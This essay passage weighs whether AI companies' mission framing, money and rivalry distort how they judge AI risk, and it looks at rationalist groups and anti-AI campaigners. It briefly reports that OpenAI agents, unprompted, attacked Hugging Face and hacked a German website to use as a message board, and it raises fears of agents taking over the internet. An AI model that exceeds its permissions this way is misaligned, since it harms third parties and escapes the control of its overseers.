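If salvation framing makes companies careless, those that talk most about humanity's fate should take fewer precautions than the rest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. These were the overall grades in the edition of December 2025:

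| Company | Mission, in brief | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | get the world safely through the arrival of powerful AI | C+ |
| OpenAI | ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | solve intelligence and use it to solve other problems | C |
| xAI | understand the universe | D |

The pattern is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The two companies with the strongest language about humanity got the best grades, and the one whose mission statement has the least about saving people got the worst. But four companies can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match could easily be luck. People might also reasonably rank the missions differently, since Musk, for example, talks about human extinction as much as anyone.

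The index relies heavily on what companies publish and tell the institute, which favors companies that write a lot about safety, as those with a grand mission are likely to do. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from superhuman AI, the area that matters most here, so the companies with the best grades did better than weak competitors.

Precautions also have to match the danger. If one company's models are three times as dangerous as a rival's and its safeguards remove half of that danger, it still creates one and a half times as much risk as the rival would with no safeguards. A safety-minded company working at the frontier could therefore deserve its better grade and still pose more risk.

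The mission-driven companies look worse when judged by changes to their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Both changes follow from the argument for building first, since a careful company that stops alone loses its influence over the others. The same reasoning could justify dropping almost any burdensome promise, and it becomes easier to use as the gap between rivals narrows.

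Seven months later, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. A leader whose mission kept him from seeing danger would have been more likely to dismiss that incident as a competitor's mistake. Amodei warned against doing so and pointed out that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too. But a company that asks everyone to slow down gives up much less than one that slows down alone.

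Giving outside evaluators access is a more convincing step because the company gives up some control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six people from the nonprofit METR employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The four groups evaluating OpenAI work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies also came close to an agreement earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

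OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. In May 2026, its agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that company officials knew about this for weeks and did not disclose it. Officials who hide an incident may be protecting the mission, the company's reputation or its share price, and outsiders can't tell which from the silence alone. Incidents are also an unreliable way to rank companies. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

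The comparison between companies gives no sign that salvation language leads to fewer precautions. It also can't show that such language makes companies safer, because founders who were already worried about AI may have chosen both the language and the precautions. Settling the question would require knowing how careful Anthropic would be if its staff thought of AI as ordinary software, which we can't learn from other companies.

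### Money, rivalry and who takes the job

The usual rival explanation is financial self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed to slow it down. The company was also telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that keep its competitors from catching up. Karpf thinks no company should decide the pace, whatever its motives, so his argument doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere.

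Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the stronger charge that the warnings are a trick to raise share prices. He argues that many AI leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without a company are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

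This survey is the closest thing we have to a comparison group for Hubinger, who put the risk above 10 percent. If working at Anthropic had greatly distorted his estimate, we might expect it to differ sharply from those of academics. The numbers are similar, but the questions differed. Hubinger meant the death of all humans within a decade, while the academics had no such deadline and could also count outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. His estimate is therefore more pessimistic relative to theirs than the numbers suggest. Hubinger and the academics could also share the same error, since nobody knows the true risk.

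Alexander's evidence also can't rule out that money makes leaders underestimate the danger. A founder may have been sincere since 2015 and still have become a little more hopeful each year that her company has the problem under control, because she owns a fortune in its shares. To detect this, someone would have to ask the same people the same question for a decade. Amodei's published statements can't be compared in this way because they answer different questions. In 2023 he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and in 2026 he wrote that people can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices, a condition he had not attached to the 2023 estimate.

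Going public gives companies a new reason to describe the danger, because they have to disclose risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. The acknowledgment is weak evidence of what its leaders believe, because lawyers want a prospectus to list anything that shareholders could later sue about.

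Rivalry explains the companies' conduct at least as well as money does. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that companies admit the risks are catastrophic and then say they are locked in a race. Benton thinks competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Both accounts could be true even if nobody misjudged the danger. In the race game, where no lives depended on the players, people chose the unsafe option more often when they were falling behind.

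Selection could matter even more. *Making Sense of the Death Race* notes that in 2015 some people thought making superintelligence safe would be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of them founded OpenAI. Anybody sure the project would end in disaster stayed away, so the founders came from the more hopeful part of the field before they had a company to defend. The unilateralist's curse predicts the same thing. Founders might also score higher on communal narcissism than other people, but nobody appears to have tested them.

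Surveys of AI staff have not settled any of this. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 91 percent of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The staff were more optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but this finding doesn't show how dangerous they think it will be. Someone who expects very capable AI may well expect more danger.

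The staff may also be better informed. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics and open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. After that, it is reasonable to believe that AI could affect billions of people, and the belief alone is not a sign of distorted judgment. But the proof does not support the further belief that the outcome depends on one particular company.

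### Small groups with the world to save

The belief also exists outside the companies. Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better gave rise to the rationalist community, where many people expect AI to cause human extinction unless somebody makes a heroic effort to prevent it. Most members lead ordinary lives, but perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs have formed there. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025).

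The best-known group, the Zizians, has links to six violent deaths. In another, Leverage Research, some researchers came to believe in demons and fought one another with occult rituals. Brennan reports that members of both groups felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived. One interviewee said that the stakes of AI give people a story in which they matter and are allowed to do weird things. In that story, small things seem very big, about as big as the big ones, so a gunfight with the police can feel like an argument over who washed the dishes.

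Mike Blume had the same belief and did well. He was depressed and unemployed when he moved into an early rationalist group house. In the mornings he told himself that the future of the observable universe depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to charities for AI safety and global health. Brennan thinks most rationalists adjust as Blume did, because the work of saving the world is largely paperwork and small changes to code.

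If high stakes don't separate Blume from the Zizians, the difference may lie in the isolation, secrecy and lack of anywhere else to go that Brennan's interviewees mention. Groups also did better when they worked on something that could visibly fail. At Leverage, teams with practical goals, such as starting a cryptocurrency, tended to stay fairly normal, while teams that spent ten hours at a time analyzing one another's minds did not.

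AI companies have many practical goals, and customers notice within hours if a model writes bad code. But the companies get hardly any such feedback about whether their systems will cause a catastrophe, so a team could learn to judge its products very accurately and still badly misjudge the risk of extinction. AI companies resemble Leverage more closely in their secrecy. Leverage's research groups kept their work from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't correct the others, and Benton worries that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

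Brennan's interviews can show how high stakes contributed to some people's grandiosity, but not how often this happens. Brennan belongs to the community and knew several interviewees, which made the interviews unusually honest but also created a risk of bias. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but are dysfunctional in more interesting ways. The problems in these groups also involved much more than estimates of risk. Brennan attributes the Zizians' turn to violence to an obscure theory that one should always escalate when threatened.

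The interviews do support one of Yudkowsky's warnings. Several people said that consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, is a dangerous idea to take seriously. One group's leader persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that almost any sacrifice to cure him was therefore worthwhile. Brennan advises readers to distrust long, abstract arguments for hurting someone or for treating one thing as so important that nothing else matters. She also suggests that the community talk more about ethical injunctions.

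### The people who want AI stopped

Campaigners against AI also believe that billions of lives depend on what they do, and this belief may distort their judgment too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained of "doomerism," by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought some of the least sensible voices had become the loudest in 2023 and 2024, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Amodei has an interest in discrediting people who want to stop his company, but he may be right about some of them.

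*Making Sense of the Death Race* makes some of the mistakes it criticizes in others. It lists inventors and scientists who harmed themselves, such as the rocket pioneer Max Valier, but leaves out the many who took similar risks and were unharmed. It also suggests that the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker who doubted that cigarettes cause lung cancer, may have died because of this mistake. Fisher died of colon cancer, which long-term smokers get 39 percent more often than other people. Out of 139 cases among smokers, about 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that smoking caused his was roughly 28 percent. The supplement calls this "a statistically decent chance" and "almost fitting," and people who want a story to be true tend to accept this sort of evidence.

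Bengio deserves the same scrutiny now that he runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. In his letter, he asks researchers to leave the companies and says LawZero lacks people like them. He wrote that he has "never been more confident" that a path exists to AI under human control, shortly after the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to the work. LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one source of bias, but it still has funders, a founder with a reputation to protect and competitors to beat.

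Bengio also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this is a protected value, and LawZero couldn't satisfy it either, since no one can build powerful AI at zero risk. Baron and Leshner found that people who say such things often accept a small enough risk anyway. Bengio probably means that the companies' risks are far too high, a claim that people can debate with evidence.

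Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe how public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post. A campaigner who gets that kind of attention for a frightening forecast has a reason to make the next one at least as frightening. If campaigners succeed in stopping AI, nobody will find out whether it would have killed anyone, so they will never have to revise their estimate of the risk.

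Both sides have made shorter-term forecasts that could help reveal some of these errors. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could be able to take over the whole internet. The same month, Benton wrote that within a couple of years, people may be sharing the world with AI agents smarter than any human. If builders and campaigners gave probabilities for a few dozen forecasts like these and agreed in advance how to judge them, outsiders could see by 2028 which side had been more overconfident about AI's progress.
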